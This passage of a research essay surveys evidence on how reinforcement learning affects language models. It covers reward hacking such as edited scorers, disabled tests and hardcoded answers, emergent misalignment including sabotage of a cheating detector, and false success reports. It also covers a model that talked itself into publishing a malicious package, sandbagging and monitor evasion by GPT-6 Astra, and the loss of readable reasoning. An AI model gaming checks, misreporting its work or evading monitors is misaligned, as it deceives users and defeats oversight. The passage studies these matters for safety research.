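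The login test has a similar weakness. It shows that models guess passwords in tasks they haven't trained on, and Anthropic knows that some of its training rewarded this. But every model compared was a finished Claude model, so the test doesn't show whether a model without that training would also guess. A person stuck at a login screen might try "admin", so a model that had only learned to imitate people might too.

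### Other explanations

Greater ability partly explains the return of specification gaming. Anthropic had tested many of its computer-use environments with older models that couldn't find some of the loopholes, so it didn't notice them until a more capable model found them. But being able to cheat doesn't explain why a model does it. METR's paid testers could also have edited a scoring program, and hardly any did. On Anthropic's measures, cheating fell while ability rose.

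Longer tasks give a model more chances to cheat. If it has a 0.1 percent chance of cheating at each step, the chance that it cheats at least once is about 1 percent over 10 steps and about 39 percent over 500. A model could therefore cheat on more tasks from one year to the next just because people give it longer ones, even if its chance of cheating at each step stays the same. This probably accounts for some of the increase, but it doesn't explain why o3 kept planning to cheat after METR told it not to.

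Faulty tests and weak graders are part of how RL produces gaming, though they are sometimes presented as alternative explanations. RL can teach a model to exploit a loophole only if the scoring contains one, which is premise 2 of the interlude argument. Developers can fix tests and graders, and the falls in Anthropic's figures may partly reflect such fixes. Grading is harder to fix when even experts can't easily judge the work.

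METR's results support premise 2 well. In nearly all the misbehavior, though, the models were trying to finish a task or to appear to have finished it, so the results don't show that RL is making them ruthless in general.

### Differences from the game-playing agents

Unlike the boat, o3 could say that its plan went against the user's wishes, although METR asked only after o3 had written the plan. Stronger evidence comes from inside Anthropic's Mythos Preview. When the model did something improper, Anthropic often found internal signals for rule-breaking or concealment active at that moment, even when the model's written reasoning did not clearly show them.

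This undermines the hope that a model will behave well once it understands what people want. It also counts against the reassuring side of premise 1, because whatever decency these models learned from human text didn't stop them. But the same understanding also helps developers, because they can ask a model what it did. Greenblatt's models usually admitted what they had done when he asked directly, whereas the agent controlling the boat couldn't answer questions.

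Some of the misbehavior is also recognizably human. During one coding task, Mythos 5 found a finished solution in the project's history and copied from it. The task didn't prohibit this. Anthropic reports that the model justified the copying as ordinary engineering and didn't tell the user about it, while its internal activity suggested that it recognized the justification as an excuse. An agent that cared only about its score would need excuses only if they helped it fool a judge. Cases like this fit premise 5 badly, at least if the excuses come from human habits and not from training with a judge.

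Language models also cheat much more on some tasks than on others. o3 cheated in fewer than one in a hundred HCAST runs but in every run of one RE-Bench task. This counts against the idea that RL has made it generally ruthless. It also makes cheating harder to find, since a model can behave sensibly in every situation its developers thought to test and still cheat in others.

The boat's trick worked only in one game, but o3 looked for answers in a task that had none, and Claude models guessed passwords in tasks they hadn't trained on. Models can therefore carry gaming habits from one task to another, which makes premise 3 more plausible than the game-playing agents alone did. So far, though, they have mostly done so between similar tasks, and a model that cheats on many kinds of technical work may still treat people decently.

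## Does reinforcement learning wear away a model's character?

A model that cheats on programming tests may or may not have changed in other ways. How it would advise someone about a sick parent, or do a different kind of work, depends on what RL has done to its character. There are at least four possibilities.

| What happened to the character | How the model behaves away from the programming tests |
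|---|---|
| It faded | Treats people well or badly depending on what scores, with no recognizable personality behind it |
| It became a worse humanlike character | Behaves as a dishonest person would, for example by lying or helping criminals, even when this earns nothing |
| It split by context | Behaves decently, except on tasks that resemble the ones where cheating paid |
| It persisted | Behaves decently, and treats the cheating as a lapse or as something the task allowed |

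The interlude argument implies that RL would make a model's character fade rather than turn it into a villain. Under premise 5, RL leaves an agent indifferent to whatever the score omits, and a villain isn't indifferent. A villain could easily be more dangerous than an indifferent agent, but its behavior would still come from human text.

### A model that learned to cheat

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known experiment on this question in November 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, either in extra training documents or in the prompt. They then trained it with RL on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training, choosing tasks with known loopholes. One cheat made the testing program exit early with a success code, so the model's solution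 counted as correct.

The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. When it did, its behavior also got sharply worse on tests of wider misconduct, which the training had never rewarded. It cooperated with malicious actors, and when asked about its goals, it reasoned in about half of its responses about how to hide bad aims behind a friendly answer. When the researchers had it work on their own project's code, including a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time.

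After ordinary safety training, which used RLHF on chat conversations, the model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

In another arm of the experiment, the researchers changed the instructions during RL to say that cheating was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated more than 99 percent of the time, but the wider misbehavior fell by 75 to 90 percent.

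The reward can't explain that drop, because the same cheating earned the same reward in both conditions. The new instructions changed what the cheating implied about the character doing it, just as explicit requests for insecure code changed what writing it implied in the SFT experiments.

An agent shaped only by reward would have little reason to care what its cheating implied about its character. A cunning one might sabotage a cheating detector so that it could keep cheating, but it would gain nothing by cooperating with a criminal. The model seems to have learned to link cheating with other wrongdoing from human text, possibly including stories about AIs that go bad. So the study is evidence that the model's humanlike character became worse rather than fading.

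That supports only part of premise 3. RL did destroy decency learned through imitation, as the premise says. But it did so through associations also learned through imitation, so human text still strongly influenced the model after RL.

The researchers made cheating easy to learn, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in normal training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) tracked an OpenAI model through its training for ability, ran some of the same tests, and found no misaligned behavior or reasoning. But successful cheating was also very rare in that training, so the model had little to generalize from.

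### Rewarding betrayal in a game

RL can also reward selfishness that breaks no rules. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Against an opponent who always cooperates, a player earns 50 points over ten rounds by always defecting, compared with 30 by always cooperating.

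In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans used RL to maximize a model's payoff against a cooperative opponent, and the model learned to defect. They then gave it three tests that were not part of its training. In the Dictator Game, a player decides how to split a sum with someone who has no say. The Social Value Orientation test measures how much a person cares about other people's payoffs compared with their own. The third was a questionnaire about narcissism. The trained model was consistently more selfish and individualistic than it had been before RL.

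This could be another case of a worse humanlike character, since a person who exploits a trusting partner is probably also stingier with a stranger. But RL could instead have taught the model a simple habit of picking whichever option gives it more points, which would also produce selfish choices in the Dictator Game. The questionnaire is more useful for telling these two explanations apart because it has no payoffs to maximize. However, it measures how a model describes itself, which may not match how it behaves.

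Researchers could check this by repeating the training with an instruction to play as ruthlessly as possible for the sake of the game. If the selfishness then stayed inside the game, as most of the misbehavior did in Anthropic's experiment, that would favor the explanation based on character.

### Are post-trained models less human?

Another approach is to measure how humanlike a model's behavior is before and after post-training. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, found that post-training makes models worse at predicting human behavior. This appears to be direct evidence that the humanlike character fades.

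A model that becomes worse at predicting people may not have lost any of its character. Suppose researchers offer people either $50 for certain or a coin toss that pays $110 or nothing, and 70 percent take the $50. A base model that has learned how people talk about money might also give the certain $50 a probability of 70 percent. A post-trained model might work out that the coin toss is worth $55 on average and choose it nearly every time. It would then predict people much less accurately, but its honesty and kindness would be unchanged.

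Improving a model's character could lower its score on a measure of how closely its responses match what people do. People sometimes lie, panic and lose their tempers, so an assistant that never does these things is a poor model of the average person. A skilled manipulator, though, may predict people very well. Good values are only one of many things that could lower the score.

It also covers all of post-training, including SFT, so it doesn't isolate the effect of RL. A model that no longer responds as people do might still accurately describe how they would respond.

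Writing style changes in a similar way. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) gave base models and their post-trained versions the same opening passages and checked how closely the continuations matched the wording of a large reference collection of text. Post-training moved the output away from ordinary human writing and toward a recognizable assistant style. A polite form letter would probably differ from ordinary writing in the same way, so this is even weaker evidence about values.

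These results do count against a strong version of the persona selection model, in which post-training only selects one of the people a base model could already imitate. The Assistant seems to have become a character unlike any typical person, but that doesn't settle whether it is still a decent one.

### Habits that belong to no character

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, whose earlier essay described how little developers had specified the Assistant's character, argued in 2026 that AI assistants' personas were becoming less coherent. He saw a conflict between the Assistant's character and a collection of habits left over from training. These habits presumably earned reward in training, but they don't express any personality or help the model pursue any goal in real use.

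In a later post, he separated such habits, which he calls reflexes, from the flexible pursuit of reward. The two respond differently to new information. A model that flatters users in order to please them should stop when a user says that flattery annoys them, but a model that flatters by reflex will carry on.

His main example is the writing style of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which has many verbal tics. A user can convince Fable that a certain phrase doesn't work on them, and Fable can explain accurately why, but then it uses the phrase again. He suspects that another language model judged Fable's writing during training and rewarded such phrases almost everywhere, so Fable never needed to take its reader into account.

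He puts the overselling that Greenblatt described in the same category. Greenblatt's models could understand that he disliked false claims of success, but they kept making them. A model trying to satisfy him, or even to fool a judge into thinking he was satisfied, should have changed its approach.

This is a partial fading of the character, because some behavior no longer comes from it. But an agent made of fixed habits would be much less dangerous than one that pursues reward flexibly. It would be very bad at breaking into an unfamiliar computer system, where every failed attempt requires a new plan.

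### Graded and ungraded tasks

The agents in the Hugging Face attack adapted to what they found, so the attack was not a reflex. In his later post, nostalgebraist mainly tries to reconcile that attack, and METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any comparable model, with his own daily use of Sol. He said he had hardly ever seen it cheat. He mostly used it to discuss software design, where there is no hidden answer to steal, but it also didn't cheat when he asked it to write code. He argued that if Sol pursued reward everywhere, it would be nearly useless, because it would waste time looking for graders that don't exist.

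To explain this, he proposes that models recognize "graded episodes", tasks that look as if they will be scored. On those tasks they do whatever earns a high score, and elsewhere they behave like the familiar Assistant. He compares this to a person who games school exams but doesn't look for a marking scheme at work.

He has an informal comparison that supports this. He sometimes asked a model to improve something repeatedly and showed it a judge's score after each attempt. The model began optimizing the score in ways that missed the point. When he removed the score and gave the model the judge's criteria as a description of what he wanted, the results were slightly worse by the judge's standard but far better by his own. He says he hasn't studied this systematically.

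People raised several objections in the comments:

- A researcher whose work he had criticized thought he gave too much weight to his own experience, since other users often see models cheat during ordinary programming. nostalgebraist replied that this was consistent with his argument, because what a user sees would depend on how they set up their tasks.
- Several people saw nothing surprising in Sol's good behavior outside graded tasks. Developers also use model judges with detailed criteria on realistic work, so they may have trained that behavior directly. Byrnes speculated that a later training stage of this kind pulls the model back towards what people want, and he expects this to fail once graders can no longer tell good work from bad.
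- Another commenter thought that the important difference was how long a model works without anyone checking on it. He had told models to keep going until a few hundred tests passed, and came back to a report of success. They had disabled 15 tests as "impossible" and written the expected answers into the code for 10 others.
- One user reported that Claude Sonnet 5 got steadily worse over several hours of failing to repair a hard drive. He thought that many bad habits appear only when a model reaches the limit of its ability.

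The last two explanations are hard to separate from nostalgebraist's, because automatically graded training tasks also tend to be long, difficult and unsupervised. To separate them, researchers would have to vary these features one at a time, for instance by giving a model the same long task with and without a visible score.

Another commenter questioned whether the hacking conflicted with the Assistant's character. He thought that character would consider a hack that hurts nobody directly inappropriate, but not abhorrent. He would have been much more surprised if Claude had tormented someone. If he is right, the character may have persisted, and people had overestimated how much it respected rules. That fits the recognizably human excuses that Anthropic found in Mythos 5, but it is uncomfortable to rely on a character that needs to picture a victim before it sees an act as seriously wrong.

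### How training could split a character

In *RL creates split personas* (August 2026), Jan Betley, whose team discovered emergent misalignment, proposed that a model rewarded for cheating learns both that cheating is fine in general and that it is fine in tasks like that one. On his account, other training tasks that reward honest behavior cancel the general lesson but not fully the specific one, because they don't resemble the tasks where the model learned to cheat.

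Suppose a model's odds of cheating start at 1 to 1,000 on every task. Each training batch with a loophole doubles the odds everywhere, and doubles them again on similar tasks. Each ordinary batch halves the odds everywhere. After ten batches of each kind, the general changes have canceled out, and the odds on ordinary tasks are still 1 to 1,000. On tasks that resemble the ones with loopholes, the odds are 1,024 times higher, so the model cheats about half the time.

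In this example, additional ordinary training would reduce both numbers but leave the gap between them. Betley concludes that perhaps no amount of alignment training will make a model reliably good as long as developers also train it on tasks that reward bad behavior.

He also thinks that a model's beliefs can split along with its values. A well-behaved model will almost never write that it is about to do something wrong, so RL can rarely reinforce such statements. But it might write that it is in a simulation where it can't do real harm. If it then cheats and earns reward, training strengthens that belief in similar situations.

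Something like this may have happened in one of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. Claude Mythos 5 was about to publish a malicious software package and observed that doing so on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then wrongly decided that it was in a simulation, because it didn't recognize the genuine authorities that vouched for its connections.

Anthropic was encouraged that its newest model stopped when it realized its surroundings were real. Betley suspects that it stopped only because it had been through less RL so far. He predicts that more RL on tasks with loopholes would teach this model, too, to conclude that it is in a simulation. Anthropic could check this by testing successive versions.

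The post reports no new experiments, and Betley says that his account is far from proven. The main rival account is that the model has one character that tries to please whatever grader it expects. Betley doubts that this covers every case. If developers rewarded one-word answers whenever a prompt contained "banana", the model would learn to give them, but he finds it hard to believe that the model would first imagine a grader with such odd tastes. But his own account doesn't easily explain why models mention graders more as RL continues. He guesses, with about 30 percent confidence, that "the grader would want this" is another all-purpose excuse. A commenter replied that thinking about the grader also raises scores on tasks where the model does nothing wrong, so it is probably more than an excuse.

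Some of the evidence for splitting comes from supervised fine-tuning. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained poison and no other dish did. When 20 percent of the recipes were poisoned, the model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions, such as how to make a quick buck. But it gave misaligned answers 4.3 percent of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7 percent of the time when the prompt said "I feel bored on a fishing trip" instead of "on a road trip".

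Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations produced a larger effect. Even when insecure code made up 90 percent of the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of the standard questions. When it had to answer the same questions as Python code, the rate was 25 percent, and for GPT-4.1 it was 43.3 percent. Training on 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code also made the models appear aligned on the standard questions, but they were still misaligned when a prompt contained hints of code.

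RLHF had the same effect in Anthropic's November 2025 study, where the model behaved well in chat but badly elsewhere. Dubiński and colleagues also found that instructions permitting the bad behavior could later trigger it, although the effect was smaller when the SFT more closely resembled RL. The success of the changed instructions in Anthropic's study may therefore depend partly on which situations the researchers tested.

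The most direct evidence from RL is an experiment in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Researchers took an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 from partway through RL and trained it on a large and varied set of real opportunities to cheat. The resulting model pursued a high score on any task, even when that required harmful or deceptive actions that its user or developer clearly wouldn't want. But it seemed aligned when nothing suggested it was being graded, and it showed no sign of the general malice found in the earlier study. It also seemed unaware of its tendency to cheat.

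On graded tasks, this model comes close to the agent in premise 5, which makes it the best evidence so far that RL can produce such behavior in a language model. Its good behavior elsewhere is evidence for a split, but Anthropic includes some cases where the highest-scoring action was also the right one. Those cases are uninformative because a pure reward-seeker would behave well in them too.

The two Anthropic experiments had different outcomes, and it isn't clear why. The earlier one started with a pretrained model and used a narrower set of programming tasks, while the later one started with a model that had already had some RL. A model whose Assistant character is better established may be less likely to take on a villainous character when it learns to cheat, but nobody has tested this by changing only the starting model.

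### What chooses the character?

A model that switches between characters needs a mechanism for switching. Marks and colleagues call this mechanism a router if the model learns it in post-training. The chatbot that switches from Alice to Bob to hide what it knows about the Olympics has a router.

A router, which selects the character a model plays, can serve a goal that none of the characters has. A chatbot trained to keep users engaged might learn to try different characters until one holds the user's attention. Each character could be sincere without caring about engagement, even though the system as a whole would be pursuing it. A model that learned through RL to recognize graded tasks and play a ruthless character on them would work in much the same way.

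Marks and colleagues see three limits on what a router could do. It would be crude compared with the characters it controls. It might not work properly in situations unlike its training. And the model would always be playing some humanlike character, so it could never act directly on alien goals. The first limit is only mildly comforting, because a crude router can still select a very capable and ruthless character.

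They accept that RL can create goal-directed behavior that belongs to no character, since AlphaZero learned to play without any human examples. But they give two reasons why this might not happen much in language models, even with more RL. Post-training may add little that is fundamentally new, and reusing the characters from pretraining is an easy way for a network to do what post-training rewards. They compare this reuse to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses in different animals instead of inventing new limbs.

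The evidence on their first reason is mixed. They cite one study in which language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, and another in which small models seem to have learned to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. They expect much larger-scale post-training to give models more chances to develop aims outside any character. They are less sure about the second reason. Characters might stop being the easy solution if developers trained models on work that no person does, such as running hundreds of factories directly. But newer models learn from text about earlier assistants, which could keep the Assistant available as a character to build on.

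"The Persona Selection Model", written in February 2026, reports the impression that its model did not become a worse guide to how assistants behave during 2025, although post-training grew substantially that year. This is useful testimony from people who work closely with these models, and the clearest statement of the case that character persists through reinforcement learning. However, no measurement supports the impression, and it predates the hacking incidents of summer 2026.

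*How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* predicts the opposite. It argues that weak RL may look like selection among characters, because it rewards traits that human characters have, such as care and helpfulness, but that under strong RL "the persona frame completely breaks", because training favors whatever earns reward, whether or not it resembles a person. The post doesn't say where the change happens or how to measure it.

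A router would make that change hard to spot. Researchers who interviewed the model would talk only to its characters, and each might honestly deny caring about the score. They would learn more by changing how a task appears to be graded and observing which character the model plays. If Marks and colleagues are right that a router would be crude, researchers could also guess what the router was optimizing for from what its training had rewarded.

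## Does the models' reasoning stay readable?

Researchers have learned a lot about models' motives by reading their chain of thought, the text that models write while they work. In Anthropic's November 2025 experiment, for example, the model that had learned to cheat wrote out how it would hide bad aims behind a friendly answer. Researchers can learn from this text only if it stays in a language that people understand, and Demski warned in 2024 that RL could turn it into a private language.

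Models write things down because they can do only so much in their heads. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers before it produces the next word, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* puts the number of layers in leading models at around 100. If a problem takes more steps than that, the model has to write an intermediate result and read it back in. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, traces OpenAI's confidence in this method to results from mid-2023, which showed that training could get pretrained models to form their own chains of thought. (Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist.)

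### Why the language might drift

In RLVR, the checker scores only the final answer, so the text before it doesn't have to be ordinary English. GRPO, the algorithm described earlier, also gives every word in a successful attempt the same credit. If a model writes "marinade" in the middle of a correct proof, training makes "marinade" slightly more likely. If this happens often enough, the model could develop a habit of writing the word without meaning anything by it, or it could start using the word to mean something.

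Developers often subtract points for length, which favors shorthand. Suppose a model can express a step in 12 words of English or 3 words of shorthand, both work equally well, and each word loses 0.001 points. The shorthand then scores 0.009 points higher. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, this difference raises the odds of shorthand by only about 9 percent. With β = 0.001, as in one of Yue's runs, it multiplies them by about 8,000.

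Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in September 2024 that you can tell developers are doing RL properly when their models stop using English in the chain of thought. On this view, English is left over from pretraining, and a well-optimized model would drop it.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, has argued that pretraining also pushes models toward readable reasoning, because a model that learned its abilities from human text has to use them through human text. A pretrained model has seen many passages in which "let me check this by substituting back" comes before a correct check, so writing that sentence helps it perform one. A string of private symbols wouldn't help, because the model has never seen what follows it. RL also can't reinforce a private language until the model starts writing in it, which it would rarely do by accident. The experiment in which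 a base model solved more problems just because its answers began with "Alright" fits this argument well.

Shah's argument is stronger against models inventing a new language than against their language changing gradually. A model can drop articles, reuse an old word in a new sense or switch between two human languages and still keep most of what pretraining taught it.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-documented public test is DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which had no example reasoning to imitate before its reinforcement learning. The model became much better at math, but its chains of thought were hard to read and mixed languages, often within one answer.

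For the successor, R1, DeepSeek started with supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand readable examples. It also added a reward for the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the intended language. DeepSeek reported that this reward slightly reduced performance.

So RL without such a safeguard made the reasoning less readable, as Demski and Karpathy expected. But a mixture of Chinese and English is still human language, and a bilingual reader could follow a lot of it. The fix also reduced performance only slightly, which suggests that R1-Zero wasn't gaining much from the mixing.

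### The strange words in o3's reasoning

The reasoning of OpenAI's o3 was much odder. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* quotes a passage that Apollo Research and OpenAI published in September 2025, in which o3 was deciding to lie about scientific data. The passage includes the words "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions".

Bronson Schoen, who worked on that study, denies that he and his colleagues picked out the strangest cases. They compared o3's word frequencies with those in 2017 web text and found that o3 used many terms far more often. The odd terms were more common on hard science questions than in alignment tests, so they weren't specific to scheming.

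Later work on o3 distinguished two effects that the quotation combines. The long repetitive loops seem to come almost entirely from OpenAI's safety training, which came after the main RL and included SFT on the chain of thought. The main RL made certain words more common and changed their meaning as training went on. Schoen considers this less dramatic drift the bigger problem for anyone monitoring a model, because a reader may recognize every word and still misunderstand the sentence.

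Arun Jose looked for the same effect in other companies' models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025). An AI grader gave higher scores to chains of thought that were harder to read. R1-Zero scored 4.59, R1 scored 4.30, and QwQ, a model from Alibaba, scored 3.78. Smaller models trained to imitate R1 scored about 3.3. Claude models were the exception and stayed readable.

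The essayist nostalgebraist doubted the result for R1, because the R1 reasoning he had seen was nearly always clear. Skeptics blamed the companies that hosted the model in Jose's tests, though Schoen thought a reply from Jose had shown that faulty hosting couldn't fully explain the result. nostalgebraist then published a repeat of the experiment with a different host. In that version, R1 produced far less gibberish and got more answers right.

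They also disagree about whether reasoning stays readable by default. nostalgebraist points out that Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi models all write much more ordinary English than o3 did, although some of them are more capable and probably had more RL. He thinks readability depends on messy details of each training setup and that o3 is an outlier. Another skeptic read hundreds of chains of thought from Chinese models and found nothing like a new language. He argued that the later OpenAI models shouldn't count as fresh evidence because they are closely related to o3.

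Schoen replies that nobody outside the companies knows which of those models were trained in a way that kept their reasoning readable. Anthropic's models, long the favorite example of naturally readable reasoning, turned out to be a bad one because Anthropic had accidentally shown the chain of thought to the grader in some training episodes for several recent models. This may have made their reasoning more presentable.

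That is a good reason to discount Claude, but nostalgebraist also has a good answer. If unreadable reasoning confirms that drift is the default, and readable reasoning only shows that a company must have prevented it, then no model could be evidence against the claim. OpenAI, the only company known to have trained on the chain of thought at the end, made it less readable in o3.

R1-Zero is better evidence than any of the commercial models because DeepSeek described how it trained the model. Its results suggest that some drift is normal, but that o3's vocabulary goes beyond it. To settle the matter, a developer would have to train the same base model twice, once with pressure on the chain of thought and once without, and publish samples from throughout both runs.

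### Plain English can leave things out

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. Readable text can be unfaithful, as when an employee writes a clear memo recommending a supplier for its prices without mentioning that his brother owns it. Text can also be faithful but hard for others to read, like accurate notes in private shorthand.

For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints about the answer to test questions and checked how often a model's reasoning mentioned the hint when it had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of those cases and R1 in 39 percent. RL on final answers at first made a model more likely to mention the hints, but the improvement leveled off. When the researchers used RL environments that rewarded an exploit, the model learned to use the exploit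 almost every time, but in most of the environments it hardly ever mentioned doing so.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy explanations of what a model did. A 2024 essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, accepts that chains of thought don't always reflect how a model solved a problem, but objects to distrusting them in general for that reason.

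Following a hint takes almost no reasoning, so a model can do it without writing anything down. Planning an elaborate sabotage probably takes many steps, and a model that can't do them all internally has to write some of them down. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025), whose authors include Shah and Pachocki, calls this written reasoning a unique opportunity for safety but concedes that some misbehavior will go unnoticed.

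There is already evidence of short reasoning that models don't write down. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity and found Mythos 5 taking account of its grader without writing about it. For now, these tools are a useful check on the written reasoning, but they sometimes produce false information and can't replace it.

### GPT-6 Astra

Monitorability is how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing or about to do, such as whether it will cause harm. It requires reasoning that is readable and reasonably complete. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra acknowledged that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes stronger wording from Astra's system card, which describes a "substantial decrease" compared with previous models.

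Astra was better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages inside innocent-looking text, and takes this to mean the risk may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

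These results mostly show what Astra can do when instructed. In OpenAI's other tests, it violated security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior. But if those flags depended partly on the chain of thought, a model that writes less incriminating text would receive fewer of them even if it behaved no better.

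Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), co-written by Pachocki, looked at the causes. It measured how well models reason without writing anything and how well they control what they write. Both skills make it easier for a model to keep something out of the text. RL and training on model-generated data can increase control over the text. Reasoning without text improved with some architecture changes and with lower perplexity in the base model.

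The perplexity result complicates the interlude argument, which treats imitation as the source of readable reasoning and RL as the threat to it. Better imitation was part of the problem here, because a model that predicts text well can do more reasoning without writing it out. A company that stopped adding RL could still lose monitorability as its pretraining improved. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies, but expects models to become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent.

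Training may be able to reverse some of the loss. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes an extra stage of post-training in which, roughly, the model gets a high reward when reading its chain of thought makes its output much easier to predict. The training doesn't use a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to fool one.

They tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, in one case through compression and in another through training that taught the model to get around a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. This is encouraging, but the method rewards reasoning that predicts what the model will do, and such reasoning may not reveal why the model does it. Similarly, a reader could predict the employee's recommendation perfectly from the supplier memo without learning the reason for it.

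### Reasoning without text

Even a perfectly readable chain of thought would be little help if the model did most of its reasoning elsewhere. Long reasoning that stays in a model's internal numbers is usually called "neuralese". The model would feed its internal state straight into another round of processing instead of writing a word and reading it back.

Text carries much less information than a model's internal state can hold. A choice among 100,000 possible tokens carries about 17 bits. An internal state of 8,000 16-bit numbers has room for 128,000 bits, though much of that space may hold nothing useful. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, from 2025, lists this loss of information among six reasons to expect models to pass their reasoning along in internal states instead of text.

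Another of the six is directly about RL. An ordinary transformer, the design behind almost all language models, can train on every word of a 10,000-word document at once, because the words are already there. A model that carries its full internal state from each word to the next has to go through them in order, which makes pretraining very slow. This design would slow RL much less, because a model in RL has to generate its attempts one word at a time anyway. Companies used to use about 100 times as much computing power for pretraining as for post-training, but xAI's announcement of Grok 4 seemed to imply equal amounts. As RL's share grows, and each attempt still gives so little information for the computing power it uses, a design that gets more reasoning out of every word becomes more attractive.

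The same post gives seven reasons why models might keep reasoning in words. All the available training text has its reasoning in words, and there are no records of human thoughts in vector form to imitate. A model that reasoned in vectors would still have to write essays and code, so it would need to translate its thoughts back into text. Researchers have known for 30 years that recurrent networks are hard to train. Companies and customers also use visible reasoning to find out why a model went wrong. The author is unsure whether reasoning will stay readable, and doubts that companies would keep it readable for long if the alternative proved much more capable.

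In September 2026, *The Information* reported that Astra used a looped transformer, which runs its input through the same layers more than once before producing a word. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, describes the worry that this was a step towards opaque reasoning. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, Pachocki answered that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

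If that is right, the loops themselves changed little. 1a3orn, a pseudonymous writer on AI, notes that running 50 layers four times allows no more steps in sequence than running 200 layers once. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, adds that making a model larger also moves some reasoning out of the text. One large open model has 94 layers with about five successive operations in each, so it does roughly 470 between one word and the next. Doubling that gives about 940, far below the 10,000 that *13 Arguments* uses as its threshold for neuralese.

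A company can't easily deepen an ordinary model after training it, but Greenblatt was concerned that competitive pressure might later lead someone to increase the number of loops in a looped one. It is unclear how far that number could rise. Researchers have run a small looped model with 64 loops, but larger ones have used as few as two, according to an AI-generated literature summary included in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, also warned against taking comfort from any limit on depth unless it is very low. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* offers a way to measure how much step-by-step reasoning a design allows between pieces of text, so that companies could publish the figure.

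Pachocki himself said that monitorability was "trending in a negative direction" for reasons that don't depend on architecture.

### What readable reasoning shows about character

Byrnes takes models' readable reasoning as a sign that RL has had limited influence on them. He compares a teenager in her first number theory class with the expert she becomes many years later, whose notes would baffle her younger self. RLVR hasn't changed models' written reasoning nearly that much, so he infers that it hasn't changed the models that much either.

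This is an argument against a total transformation, but it can't rule out a smaller and more important one. A mathematician may reach an idea through a wordless hunch and write it up in standard terms. RL could likewise change how a model chooses between options while its written reasoning stays the same.

The readability of a model's reasoning also doesn't show whether the model is decent or callous. The cheating model in Anthropic's experiment wrote about its bad aims in clear sentences, and human text contains plenty of villains who explain themselves clearly. If OpenAI's tests are right, Astra became better behaved even as it became harder to monitor.

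If a model's reasoning stops being readable, people mainly lose a way to check its motives. Good behavior looks the same whether a model is sincere or expects to be graded, and the chain of thought has been one of the few places where the difference sometimes showed. The chain of thought is most useful when nobody has trained the model to make it look good, because rewarding pleasant reasoning may make it easier to read but less informative about the model's motives.

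## Can training preserve humanlike dispositions as reinforcement learning grows?

Readable reasoning can help developers notice that a model's character is getting worse, but they also need a way to prevent it. Their ability to do so depends on how much niceness a model loses for a given gain in competence. Suppose a round of RLVR raises a model's success rate on programming tasks from 40 to 60 percent, while the share of its reports that hide a failure rises from 1 to 3 percent. The model has lost 2 points of honesty for 20 points of skill. A better method might produce the same gain while losing only 0.2 points of honesty.

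A training method that did a tenth as much damage to humanlike dispositions per round of reinforcement learning (RL) would be a big improvement. But if the damage adds up, ten rounds with that method would do as much damage as one round with the old one. If RL keeps growing, developers need either a method that does no damage or a remedy that scales with the amount of RL.

In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026), Byrnes accepts that there seem to be ways to reduce the damage from RLVR, such as inoculation prompting, but he still strongly expects more RLVR to make models less nice. He calls the speed of this change "unclear", but thinks it's a bad sign that a comparatively small amount of RLVR has already caused obvious problems. Even if he is right that RLVR makes models less nice, he could be too pessimistic, because if the loss is slow, other training might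 repair it as fast as it happens.

### Asking for the bad behavior

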